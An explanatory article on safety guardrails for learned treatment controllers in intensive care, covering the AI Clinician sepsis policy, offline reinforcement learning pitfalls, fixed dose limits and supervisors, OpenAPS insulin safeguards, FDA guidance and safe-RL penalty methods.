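# Safety guardrails for learned controllers in clinical decision support

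## What a learned controller does in clinical care and how it can cause harm

A learned controller is software that chooses or recommends changes to a treatment setting using a rule learned from data. The setting can be the rate of a drug infusion, an insulin dose, or the pressure and oxygen concentration on a ventilator. Much of the research concerns intensive care, where staff readjust such settings around the clock and where monitors and electronic records already collect much of the information a controller would need. A bad dose there can injure a patient within the hour, and a rule that is wrong for one kind of patient can do the same damage in every hospital that installs it. These risks have led to interest in guardrails, meaning any constraint on what a learned controller may do or when it may do it.

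### The control loop

Every device that adjusts treatment by feedback works in a loop of four parts. A sensor measures something about the patient, a controller turns the measurement into a setting, an actuator applies the setting, and the patient's body responds, which changes the next measurement. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) describes this loop for intravenous fluid. A blood pressure monitor supplies the reading, the controller subtracts it from a target to get the error and calculates an infusion rate from that error, and a pump delivers fluid at that rate.

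*The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) points out that a clinician who reads a patient's oxygen and carbon dioxide levels and then adjusts the ventilator is the controller in a manual loop. When the clinician leaves the bedside, the loop is open and nothing responds if the patient gets worse. An automatic controller keeps the loop closed. The target seldom changes, so the controller's main job is to bring the patient back to it after a disturbance, such as a stiffening lung or a disconnected tube.

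In advisory use, the controller recommends a change and a clinician decides whether to make it. In automatic use, the pump or ventilator carries out the controller's output without anyone approving each change. Some advisory systems need staff to type in the readings and set the pump by hand, while others are fully connected and need only approval. Avital and colleagues observe that the algorithm can be nearly the same in all three arrangements, so a manufacturer can turn an advisory product into an automatic one by connecting a pump or removing the approval step. A record of safe advisory use is therefore weak evidence that automatic use is safe, because clinicians may have prevented some harm by rejecting bad advice. The software did not choose its own target in any of the ten fluid systems that Avital and colleagues reviewed.

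Engineers design most working controllers by hand. The commonest type across industry is the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, which adds up three terms:

u(t) = K₁·e(t) + K₂·∫e(t)dt + K₃·de(t)/dt

Here e is the error and u is the setting. The first term responds to the present error, the second to error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants. Other hand-designed controllers follow if-then rules taken from clinicians, or use a mathematical model of the patient to predict the results of possible settings some steps ahead and choose the best one. Adaptive controllers are close to learned ones because they retune their constants to the individual patient, but an engineer fixes the formula beforehand.

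A learned controller gets its rule from an algorithm rather than from a person. The algorithm searches the data for the rule that scores best on a measure the developers chose.

### The AI Clinician: state, action, reward and policy

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, a much-discussed system built to recommend treatment doses for patients with sepsis. Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure, and blood pressure often falls. Clinicians raise it mainly with intravenous fluid, which fills the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can narrow the vessels enough to starve tissues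 of blood. Doctors disagree on the right balance, and practice varies widely.

Komorowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions. They trained on 80% of the records from 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital, and ran the final test on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American units.

The *state* is the information the controller has about a patient at a given moment. The team took 48 variables per patient (vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses, treatment so far) and summarised them in four-hour steps for up to 72 hours. A clustering algorithm then sorted all the summaries into 750 groups of similar condition. The patient's current group is the only information about the patient that the AI Clinician uses.

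An *action* is a choice of dose. The team divided each treatment into five levels, none and four ranges, which gives a grid of 25 combinations:

| Level | Fluid (millilitres per 4 hours) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kilogram per minute, as norepinephrine) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

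The *reward* is the score that the algorithm is designed to maximise. Here it was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. Each step of delay multiplied the reward by 0.99, so a reward of +100 after fourteen steps counted as about 87 at the start (100 × 0.99¹⁴).

The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action. To find it, the team counted how often each dose, given in each state, had led to each possible next state. From those counts the algorithm calculated a value Q(s, a) for every pair: the reward to expect after giving dose a in state s and following the policy from then on. The finished policy picks the dose with the highest value,

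π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a).

A dose that leads to death as often as to survival has a value near zero. The team repeated the whole procedure with 500 different clusterings and kept the model whose estimated performance had the highest lower confidence bound.

On the test records, the learned policy had an estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians' treatment, on a scale from −100 to +100. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Komorowski and colleagues claimed that the value of the AI Clinician's choices was on average reliably higher than that of human clinicians and that the system could improve outcomes, though they also called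 for prospective trials. The 84.5 is an off-policy evaluation, meaning that it was estimated from the records of patients whom clinicians had treated under a different policy. Jeter and colleagues disputed it within months. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

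### Learning from past records, and what can go wrong

A reinforcement learning program can play millions of rounds of a game and lose most of them, but nobody can allow it to learn that way on patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care*, a review by Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja of AI that recommends treatment, gives this as the reason why almost all such work in intensive care is offline. An offline algorithm learns its policy from records of past treatment and never tries an action of its own. Simulated patients ("digital twins") might one day let a policy practise safely, but the review reports that nobody has yet used them for this at scale. An offline policy cannot learn what the records lack, and several of the failures described below result from this limit.

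Some doses have very little data behind them. The AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 doses make 18,750 combinations. The training set held 13,666 admissions of roughly fourteen steps each, which would give about ten observations per combination if clinicians had spread their choices evenly. Their choices were uneven, and only 35% of the Boston patients received a vasopressor at any point. Selecting the dose with the highest estimated value makes the problem worse, because a dose with six records and six survivors will beat one with six hundred records and mixed results, even though the difference may be due entirely to luck. Komorowski and colleagues guarded against this by discarding transitions that appeared fewer than five times. In their 2019 reply, they also offered as evidence of safety that more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended dose in 513 of the 750 states. This is some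 evidence of safety, but in the remaining 237 states, nearly a third, the policy recommended a dose that at most 5% of clinicians had chosen.

A subtler problem is that many of the clinicians' reasons for their decisions were never recorded. The sickest patients tend to get the most treatment, so a naive analysis associates treatment with death. In an extreme case that the AI Clinician's developers encountered, doctors who judge further care futile may stop the vasopressor, and the patient dies soon after. An algorithm trained only on doses and deaths would learn from a decision that was not meant to save the patient. The developers used a rule of thumb to exclude patients who died within 24 hours of the end of the data and whose vasopressor had been given earlier and then stopped. Such a rule only works for reasons that someone has anticipated. Jeter and colleagues had published the course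 of one patient whose doctors tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with hardly any increase in vasopressor, and the developers replied that external factors most probably explained it. They may well be right, but those factors are also missing from the data available to an algorithm. *Precision medicine in sepsis* warns that a model trained on routine records may recommend what clinicians did instead of what would have worked.

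The reward used to train a controller can leave out a harm. The AI Clinician's scoring gives +100 both to a patient who goes home well and to one who survives on permanent dialysis. Its policy would have nearly doubled the time patients spent on vasopressors, yet a nonfatal injury from these drugs would not lower the score. Rewarding short-term measures such as blood pressure does not reliably solve the problem. Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which patients had better blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation but worse survival later. Sabounchi and colleagues want rewards that combine several aims, plus explicit constraints that rule out clearly harmful actions whatever the reward. This seems sensible, but someone must still decide how to weigh kidney damage against blood pressure. Hand-designed controllers have had the same problem. von Platen and colleagues note that early ventilator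 controllers considered only gas exchange, and that keeping carbon dioxide on target can require breaths large enough to injure the lung.

Readings can also be false. If a pressure sensor slips and shows 50 when the true value is 80, an automatic controller will raise the vasopressor in a patient who does not need it, whereas a nurse would probably look at the patient first. Bad measurements corrupt a learned controller's training records as well as its live input. The AI Clinician's developers found norepinephrine entered under more than 10,000 different free-text labels in the test database. Their data also listed laboratory results at the time staff drew the blood, so the model had some values before any clinician could have.

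Drugs and fluids take time to act, and sensors take time to respond. A controller that sees no change yet may increase the dose again, and when both increases take effect, the patient overshoots the target. The controller then cuts back too far, and the patient swings past the target in the other direction. A slow sensor caused these swings in a hand-designed PID controller for blood acidity that Coon and colleagues tested on dogs in 1978. With a learned policy, the difficulty is that the algorithm has to connect a treatment to effects that appear many decisions later. A litre of fluid, for example, may help at noon and flood the lungs the next day. The four-hour step also hides brief changes, because a ten-minute fall in blood pressure all but disappears in a four-hour average. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the step was "quite coarse" and a compromise with the available data.

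Finally, the controller's patients may differ from those in its training data, which is called distribution shift. The cause can be a different mix of illnesses, another hospital's habits, a new drug or a new brand of monitor. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* attributes much of the limited reliability of existing models to training on single centres or narrow populations. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* reports that outside evaluators have found that the performance of some prediction tools declines from one setting to another, including the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that warns of sepsis. The AI Clinician was tested on 128 outside units, a wide test by the standards of the field, but its developers had to exclude another 331 units from the same database because their records were too patchy. Hospitals with similarly patchy records might still want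 to buy such a system, though the test did not cover them.

### What is in use in 2026

Hand-designed controllers treat patients every day, and many do so automatically. The clearest example is the implanted pacemaker or defibrillator, which senses the heart's electrical signals and delivers pacing or a shock by preset rules. In *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management*, AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues (2026) call these devices the established clinical form of closed-loop care. By 2020, three controllers that adjust oxygen for newborn babies were on sale, but all the carbon dioxide controllers that von Platen and colleagues found had gone no further than proof of concept. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved a semi-automatic insulin system for diabetes. Avital and colleagues found fluid controllers at every stage from computer simulation to approved product.

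Hospitals also use learned software, but mostly for prediction. The Epic Sepsis Model raises an alert and staff decide on treatment, so it is not a controller in the sense used here.

Learned controllers that recommend a dose or a setting remain almost entirely in research. For heart rhythm, AbuBaha and colleagues cite reinforcement learning only in computational studies. For insulin after heart surgery, Sabounchi and colleagues describe a policy that has gone somewhat further, with several rounds in which its recommendations proved at least as safe and acceptable as those of experienced clinicians. One of the newest controllers, VentPilot, recommends ventilator settings. Lee and colleagues published it on 1 October 2026 with data on 4,296 adults. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), patients whose care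 resembled the recommendations had 5.0 more days off the ventilator in a Seoul cohort of 283 and 3.1 more in a Mayo Clinic cohort of 1,011. Nobody had treated those patients on VentPilot's advice. This is the same kind of evidence as for the AI Clinician eight years earlier, and it is open to the same doubt, since patients whose care follows an expected course may simply be easier to treat.

The wider literature is similar. Sabounchi and colleagues found no prospective trial showing that AI of this kind improves patients' outcomes at the bedside, though their narrative review could have missed one. In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) searched systematically for randomised trials and describe the clinical impact as uncertain because most studies focus on building models. Another review, *Artificial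 Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, reports that more than 95% of studies are retrospective.

Researchers disagree about how to protect against these failures. AbuBaha and colleagues, among others, would set fixed limits outside the controller and have a separate, simpler program, called a supervisor, veto any output that exceeds them. Others would train the policy itself to avoid doses that are harmful or that clinicians have rarely given. Some would let the controller act only when a measure of its uncertainty is low. Sabounchi and colleagues would leave the decision with clinicians, who could accept, modify or override each recommendation.

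## The case for fixed limits outside the controller

One response to these failures is to stop relying on the learned controller for safety. The controller may compute any dose, but a separate, ordinary program, written by hand and short enough to read in full, determines how much of that dose the pump delivers. Automated insulin systems already work in much the same way.

One reason to put fixed limits outside the controller is that a learned policy is hard to check. A panel of doctors could in principle read all 750 of the AI Clinician's recommendations, but a neural network that takes in 48 continuous measurements has no such list. Testers can only sample its outputs, and they may miss a combination of readings that produces a tenfold overdose. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), a standard for controllers that adjust treatment by feedback,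 warns that classical methods of software validation can be insufficient to keep risks acceptable under all clinical conditions. The warning applies to hand-designed controllers too.

A fixed limit works no matter how the controller reached its answer. If the pump cannot run above 0.50, no error in the training records, the reward or the sensor can make it run at 5.0. Testers can also test the limit on every combination of current dose and request. With doses in steps of 0.01, there are 51 possible current doses from 0 to 0.50 and 101 possible requests from 0 to 1.00. A computer can run all 5,151 pairs in under a second. The manufacturer can retrain the policy on new records without proving the limit again. Clinicians can read the numbers and argue about them without knowing machine learning.

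### Range, step and cumulative limits

A range limit is a fixed minimum and maximum for a dose or setting. A step limit is a fixed maximum change per adjustment or per unit of time. A cumulative limit is a fixed maximum for the total delivered over a period, such as the litres of fluid a patient may receive in a day.

One line of arithmetic applies the range and step limits together. Let r be the dose that the controller requests and u the dose now running. L and U are the bottom and top of the range, and d⁺ and d⁻ are the largest permitted increase and decrease. The new dose is

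u′ = min( max( r, L, u − d⁻ ), U, u + d⁺ ).

In clipping, the inner part raises a request that is too low, and the outer part cuts one that is too high. A request within the limits passes through unchanged.

The formula is easy to misapply. The value of u must be the dose the pump is actually delivering, which may differ from the last command if the pump missed a message. The step limit must also account for time. If the rule allows a change of 0.05 per adjustment and a bug makes the controller adjust every minute, the dose can rise by 0.40 in eight minutes without breaking the rule. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a related example in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). A manufacturer might build a device that applies a dosing table more often than the once an hour tested in a clinical study. FDA advises manufacturers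 to consider how the faster updates could affect the patient.

Another problem arises when automatic control starts from a dose outside the range. Suppose a doctor has manually set a drug's dose to 0.60, and the range ends at 0.50. The formula cuts the dose to 0.50 at once, even if the step limit allows a decrease of only 0.05. The FDA recommends entrance criteria, which are conditions that must hold before automatic control begins. A starting dose within the range would be a sensible criterion.

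A cumulative limit requires a record of past doses. If C is the maximum for the period and A is the amount already delivered in it, the next interval of length Δt can deliver at most C − A, so the rate cannot exceed (C − A)/Δt. Applied strictly, this rule cuts the rate to zero once the patient has received the maximum. That may be acceptable for intravenous fluid, but stopping a vasopressor suddenly could kill the patient. For such drugs, it makes more sense for the limit to block further increases and alert a clinician.

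### The supervisor

The supervisor applies these limits by altering the controller's output, blocking it or switching the controller off. It is useful only if it keeps working when the controller goes wrong, so the two should share as few causes of failure as possible.

Sensors are the most obvious shared cause of failure. If a slipped blood pressure sensor leads the controller to raise the vasopressor dose, a supervisor that checks the increase against the same sensor will allow it because both programs use the same false reading.

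Range and step limits avoid this problem because they use only the requested dose, the current dose and the time, with no measurement from the patient. A rule such as "no increase while the pressure is above 75" depends on a measurement, so it needs its own sensor. If the patient's main reading comes from an arterial line, an arm cuff could serve as a slower second source.

Fixed limits are also more reliable on hardware separate from the controller's. If the controller and the supervisor run on one processor, a single crash can stop both. If they share a clock that runs fast, the step limit allows changes too often. A maximum built into the pump is a strong safeguard because it works even if the controller's computer has failed.

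FDA mentions supervisory layers as one way to handle faults and extra sensors as a way to provide redundancy, but it leaves the architecture to manufacturers. It asks them to analyse any single fault and possible interactions between faults. FDA also notes that a sensor accurate enough for a stand-alone monitor may not be accurate enough for automatic control.

### A worked example with norepinephrine

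The numbers in this example are illustrative, not clinical advice. A patient is receiving norepinephrine at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the controller requests 0.40. The hospital has set a range of 0 to 0.50, so the range limit allows the request. It would have blocked a request for 4.0. Range limits work best against errors of that kind, such as a misplaced decimal point or a wrong unit.

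A step limit does catch the jump. With a maximum change of 0.05 per 15 minutes, the formula gives

min( max( 0.40, 0, 0.05 ), 0.50, 0.15 ) = 0.15.

If the controller keeps requesting 0.40, the dose gets there in six steps, and the sixth comes 75 minutes after the first. That gives staff more than an hour to notice a mistaken request, but it would also make a patient in sudden shock wait 75 minutes for a dose that was needed at once. Staff could override the limit, but the patient's safety would then depend on someone being at the bedside, and automatic control is supposed to reduce that dependence.

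The step limit also fails to stop a persistent fault. If a faulty controller keeps requesting increases however high the dose already is, the dose still reaches 0.50 in eight steps, even though every step stays within the limit.

| Minutes after the first change | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 105 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient in shock, correct request of 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
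| Faulty controller, requests keep rising | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The delivered doses are identical for the first six steps. No rule based only on delivered doses, such as a cumulative limit, can distinguish these cases before minute 90. By then each patient has received 24.75 micrograms per kilogram since the first change. A limit tight enough to stop the faulty controller at 0.30 would also stop the correct treatment at 0.30.

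A cumulative limit can bring in a person who has other information, and a forced review does so more directly. If the hospital required a clinician's approval for any rise of more than 0.15 above the last approved dose, the supervisor would hold both patients at 0.25 from minute 30 until somebody had examined them. The patient in shock would still wait, but a prompt review would make the wait much shorter than 75 minutes.

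Reviews are especially important because automatic control can hide a patient's decline. FDA warns that a device may keep a measurement steady by changing the treatment, so the patient monitor's alarm never sounds. If blood pressure stays on target while the norepinephrine dose rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the rising dose may be the only sign of trouble. FDA therefore recommends that a device alert users when the device is nearing its safe operating limits, for example when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.

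A more serious weakness of fixed limits is that a learned controller can still do harm with ordinary doses. The AI Clinician's highest vasopressor level started at 0.45, so a ceiling of 0.50 would have left almost all of its recommendations unchanged, including any based on chance patterns in sparse records. The ceiling would allow a dose of 0.30 even for a patient who needed no vasopressor.

Limits also change how a controller performs. The AI Clinician's estimated values were for patients who kept receiving the doses the policy chose. If a supervisor clips some of those doses, the estimates no longer describe the treatment patients get. Evaluators therefore have to test the controller and its limits together.

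### Increases and decreases

Step limits should often differ for increases and decreases. With insulin, an overdose can be dangerous within hours, while a short interruption usually does little harm. Insulin systems therefore restrict increases and allow an immediate drop to zero. With oxygen, the minimum matters most, and the FDA gives the example of an anaesthesia machine that should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the level in ordinary air.

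For norepinephrine, neither raising nor lowering the dose is reliably safe. A sudden decrease can make blood pressure collapse, so a designer might allow increases of 0.05 per 15 minutes but decreases of only 0.02. If the controller then raised the dose to 0.50 by mistake, it would need twenty steps to return to 0.10. That would take almost five hours, too long for a patient with dangerously high blood pressure.

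The designer could instead make the limit depend on the patient's condition and allow larger increases when the pressure is very low. This would shorten the wait in sudden shock. It would also make the safety rule depend on the pressure sensor again, so a slipped sensor with a false reading of 50 would permit the fastest increases when they were least appropriate.

### Limits in automated insulin delivery

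Automated insulin systems show how such limits work. A glucose sensor under the skin typically sends a reading every five minutes, and a controller adjusts an insulin pump in response. The pump delivers insulin as a slow background flow, at a speed called the basal rate, and in larger single doses called boluses, mostly at meals. Companies publish little about their algorithms, but OpenAPS, an open-source design that people with diabetes use to build their own systems, documents its limits and the reasons for them. Its algorithm is hand-designed and includes no complicated machine learning, but the same limits could constrain a learned controller.

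OpenAPS sets the maximum temporary basal rate at the lowest of three values: the pump's own maximum, three times the highest basal rate in the patient's daily schedule, and four times the rate scheduled at that moment. If the pump's maximum is 4.0 units per hour, the highest scheduled rate is 1.0 and the current one is 0.6, the three values are 4.0, 3.0 and 2.4, so the limit is 2.4. The developers chose the limit so that insulin should never flow faster than fast-acting carbohydrates can counteract. Even after the worst malfunction, a patient who is awake and notices the problem could then prevent harm by eating.

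A pump controlled by OpenAPS ignores any command above the pump's own maximum. OpenAPS runs on a separate computer, so this check does not depend on the controller's hardware.

The original version of the algorithm, oref0, cannot give boluses. Pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally have no effective limit on how often they give one, so a bug that repeated a permitted bolus could deliver a lethal total. Repeating a temporary basal command only makes it last slightly longer.

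The next limit concerns insulin that is still active in the body. Even fast-acting insulin takes over an hour to reach its peak effect, so the system has to count doses that have yet to act fully. OpenAPS estimates the active amount, called insulin on board (IOB), from past doses and a curve for how insulin wears off. In general form,

IOB(t) = Σ dᵢ · f(t − tᵢ),

where dᵢ is the dose given at time tᵢ, and f falls from 1 to 0 over the hours that insulin acts. An ordinary cumulative limit is the special case in which f stays at 1 for the whole period and then drops to 0. OpenAPS counts a temporary basal rate by its difference from the scheduled rate, so the total can be negative.

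The estimate of insulin on board (IOB), the insulin still active in the body, also gives a simple glucose forecast. The forecast is the current glucose minus the product of IOB and the patient's insulin sensitivity. With a glucose of 200 mg/dL, 2 units of IOB and an expected fall of 40 mg/dL per unit, the forecast is 120 mg/dL. The default limit on IOB is zero, so a new system can withhold insulin but does not add extra for high glucose until the user raises the limit. AndroidAPS, a related phone app, has the same kind of limit. According to AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features*, automatic dosing stops whenever IOB is above the limit, for instance after a large meal bolus.

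When glucose is below a threshold (by default, 30 mg/dL under the target range) and is not rising, OpenAPS suspends basal insulin by setting the rate to zero for 30 minutes at a time. It can also reduce the rate earlier if the forecast is below target. Some commercial controllers only suspend and resume insulin, and FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate entry for them. On 3 February 2026, FDA (2026) cleared Medtronic's predictive low-glucose software, which has no user interface of its own and works through a compatible pump or app.

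The suspension rule in OpenAPS relies on the same glucose sensor as the rest of the controller, so a sensor fault can make it fail. Lying on the sensor may cause a falsely low reading. The system then withholds insulin, which does little harm for a short time. A falsely high reading is more dangerous because the controller may add insulin and the suspension rule will not respond. The limits on basal rate and insulin on board still apply, since neither uses the glucose reading.

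Because of these limits, the oref0 algorithm delivers insulin too slowly to replace a mealtime bolus. A later version, oref1, allows small boluses, and the developers replaced the outright ban on boluses with several checks. Before each bolus, the system sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to bring glucose back to a safe range even if the patient absorbs no more food. It also checks the pump's history and reservoir level to confirm that its records include all the insulin delivered.

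Each of these small boluses is at most one third of the insulin the patient currently needs, so if two controllers gave one at once by mistake, the patient would still receive at most two thirds. AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features* gives the limit as half, so the same mistake would deliver at most the full amount. AndroidAPS also limits the bolus to a set number of minutes' worth of basal insulin and to the remaining IOB allowance, and uses the smallest of the three values.

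The OpenAPS developers cite millions of hours of use and report that the limits also made the system robust to wrong settings and bad sensor data. This is their own account, without a comparison group. It is reasonable evidence that people can tolerate such limits, but much weaker evidence of how much harm the limits prevented.

### Who sets the numbers

Several parties usually share the choice of limits. The manufacturer can fix ceilings in the software, and the hospital, prescriber or patient can choose lower limits. The FDA expects the manufacturer to explain how a device keeps to the drug's official labelling, for example on the maximum rate and the total dose over time. It also asks for a description of which settings users can change, over what range and in what increments.

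AndroidAPS limits the basal rate in two layers. Users set their own maximum, which the manual suggests should be four times the highest rate in their profile. The software also caps the rate by patient type: 2 units per hour for a child, 5 for a teenager, 10 for an adult, 12 for an insulin-resistant adult and 25 in pregnancy. A parent can choose a lower limit for a child but cannot exceed 2 without changing the patient type. The highest cap is more than twelve times the lowest, so a single cap for everyone would be too low to be useful for some patients or dangerously high for others. The caps also depend on someone selecting the right patient type.

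US regulation of commercial insulin controllers also leaves dose and rate limits to manufacturers. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) put these controllers in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and set special controls, which are legal requirements for that type of device. The rule resulted from FDA's 2019 review of Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ controller. It contains no maximum dose or rate. FDA relies on clinical data, software validation, user training and labelling to address the risk of inappropriate drug delivery.

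The special controls require manufacturers to trace every hazard to a measure that controls it and to validate all those measures in the final design. The controller must operate safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds, and therapy must stay safe when communication fails. For example, the Omnipod 5 delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal rate after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to Innolitics, which publishes clearance documents. The controller must also store a record of its commands, malfunctions and alarms.

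Unless FDA agrees to an alternative, the controller may take glucose readings only from sensors cleared for this purpose and command only pumps cleared for it. Because the pump has its own clearance, its built-in limits can apply no matter which controller the patient connects.

### FDA's 2023 guidance and the international standard

FDA's 2023 guidance covers a much wider group of devices, including those that automatically adjust ventilators, anaesthetics, fluids and vasopressors. It applies only to devices that make adjustments automatically, so a purely advisory system such as the AI Clinician appears to fall outside it. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can use another approach that satisfies the law.

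FDA recommends considering constraints that correspond closely to range, step and cumulative limits. These include upper and lower limits on delivery, its rate of change, and the total delivered over time, including any part the body has not yet responded to. FDA also lists allowable overshoot and undershoot. It gives no general numbers for dose limits and notes that some constraints will not suit every device.

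FDA asks manufacturers to verify that a device works under normal and foreseeable worst-case conditions, which can include testing all combinations of user-adjustable settings. Where two automatic controllers may treat the same patient, such as one for blood pressure and one for depth of anaesthesia, manufacturers should study how each affects the other. This also matters for fixed limits, because two doses can be harmful together even when each is within its limits.

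FDA states that its guidance is not intended to provide specific recommendations on machine learning and advises manufacturers to discuss their design and test plans with the agency. It still asks those who use machine learning to describe the model's architecture and training process, how they collected the data and divided them between training and testing, and how well the patients in the data represent the intended patients. These details could help a reviewer spot distribution shift. FDA's design recommendations leave open whether a learned controller needs tighter limits than a hand-designed one, or a fully independent supervisor.

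No later document has replaced the guidance, and FDA still listed it as final in February 2026. New quality-system rules took effect that month, but FDA considers them substantially similar to the old ones. Two newer documents concern devices with AI in general. One is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it covers the content of applications as well as design, development, deployment and maintenance. It was still a draft in July 2026, and an FDA agenda put the final version on its lower-priority B-list.

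The other, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its application and then make the covered updates without a new application. This strengthens the argument for limits outside the controller, because those limits can stay the same while the policy changes. That advantage disappears if the plan also lets the manufacturer loosen the limits.

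FDA recommends that manufacturers follow the international standard IEC 60601-1-10 or an equivalent method. The standard sets requirements for analysing, designing, verifying and validating a controller, and IEC explicitly includes adaptive controllers and neural networks in its scope. The current version is the 2007 edition with amendments from 2013 and 2020. ISO's *IEC/AWI 60601-1-10* lists a second edition as under development. The catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), *IEC 60601-1-10 ED2*, shows that the working draft was approved for registration as a committee draft in December 2025 and gives 28 May 2026 as the date for the committee draft.

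## The case for building safety into training

A supervisor corrects a dose after the policy has chosen it. A policy trained without the supervisor does not account for these corrections. Many researchers prefer to put the constraints into training, where the algorithm can search for the best policy that satisfies them. They expect this policy to do better than one whose doses are corrected afterward, because it can plan around the constraints.

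The difference is clearest when two treatments work together. Suppose a patient with sepsis is accumulating too much fluid, and the controller requests less fluid and more norepinephrine to keep the blood pressure up. The cut in fluid passes the supervisor's limits, but the step limit allows only a fraction of the increase in norepinephrine. The patient then gets too little of both, a combination that neither the policy nor any clinician selected. A policy trained with the step limit could learn to raise the norepinephrine first and cut the fluid later.

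Planning can also make up for the delay a step limit causes. In the earlier norepinephrine example, a patient who needs 0.40 at noon gets it at 13:15 if a clipped policy first requests it at noon. A policy that has learned about the limit could start raising the dose at 10:45 and reach 0.40 by noon. This only works if the records contain some early sign that the patient's blood pressure will fall, and if the sign is false, the patient receives extra vasopressor unnecessarily.

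Researchers can build constraints into training in four main ways. They can penalise unsafe decisions in the reward, limit expected harm, make the algorithm's estimates pessimistic for doses that clinicians rarely gave, or remove large changes from the set of actions.

### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method is to subtract points for unsafe decisions. Clinicians first describe what counts as unsafe, such as giving no treatment when blood pressure is very low. Developers then find the decisions in the training records that fit the description, subtract a penalty p from the reward for each one, and run the learning algorithm again. The new reward is

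r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − p if the decision is unsafe, and r(s, a) otherwise.

The size of the penalty p matters because the algorithm compares only total rewards. On the AI Clinician's scale from −100 to +100, one percentage point of survival is worth 2 points, ignoring the discount for delay. A penalty of 30 points therefore equals 15 percentage points of survival. If the algorithm estimates that an unsafe dose raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, it will still choose that dose. When an estimate is based on only a few records, an error of that size is quite possible.

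### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

Much of the early work on this approach for sepsis came from the University of York and Imperial College London. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) looked for sudden changes in a learned policy's vasopressor doses. Norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a dose change affects patients quickly. A sharp rise in dose can cause very high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm, and a sharp fall can make blood pressure collapse.

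The team trained a policy similar to the AI Clinician, with the same grid of 25 actions. A neural network estimated the value of each action from 47 patient features. The largest possible jump in vasopressor dose was between none and the top level, which had a median of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Among 2,160 test patients, the learned policy's recommendations made this jump from one step to the next at least once in 35% of patients, compared with 2.6% for clinicians' actual doses.

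Jia and colleagues then changed the design in two ways. They added the change from the previous dose to the state, so that the network could take it into account. They also added a penalty to the loss, which is the error that training tries to minimise:

λ · max( |Δ| − 0.75, 0 ).

Here Δ is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This differs slightly from changing the reward, but the purpose is the same.

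| | Patients with the largest jump | Share of time with a vasopressor | Estimated value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| First learned policy | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Redesigned policy | 170 (7.87%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The redesign reduced the number of patients with the largest jump by 77.5%, though that number was still three times the clinicians'. It also reduced the policy's advantage over clinicians, as estimated from past records, by about three quarters, from 3.74 points to 0.91.

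The penalty also has a gap. A jump from the lowest non-zero level, with a median of 0.04, to the top level is a change of 0.746, just under the threshold of 0.75, so it is neither penalized nor counted as a large jump. Jia and colleagues report that the recommendations became much smoother overall, which suggests that the policy did not simply switch to jumps of 0.746. They made both design changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The penalty may have contributed little, because it depends on which dose has the highest value. That choice changes abruptly during training, and the usual training methods need a penalty that changes smoothly.

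A year later, *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) placed the same experiment within a wider hazard analysis. (Its count of clinicians' patients with large jumps is 60 instead of 57.) Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers examined how each step of treatment could go wrong. They identified six hazards in giving vasopressors, including a missing dose, a delay and the wrong drug.

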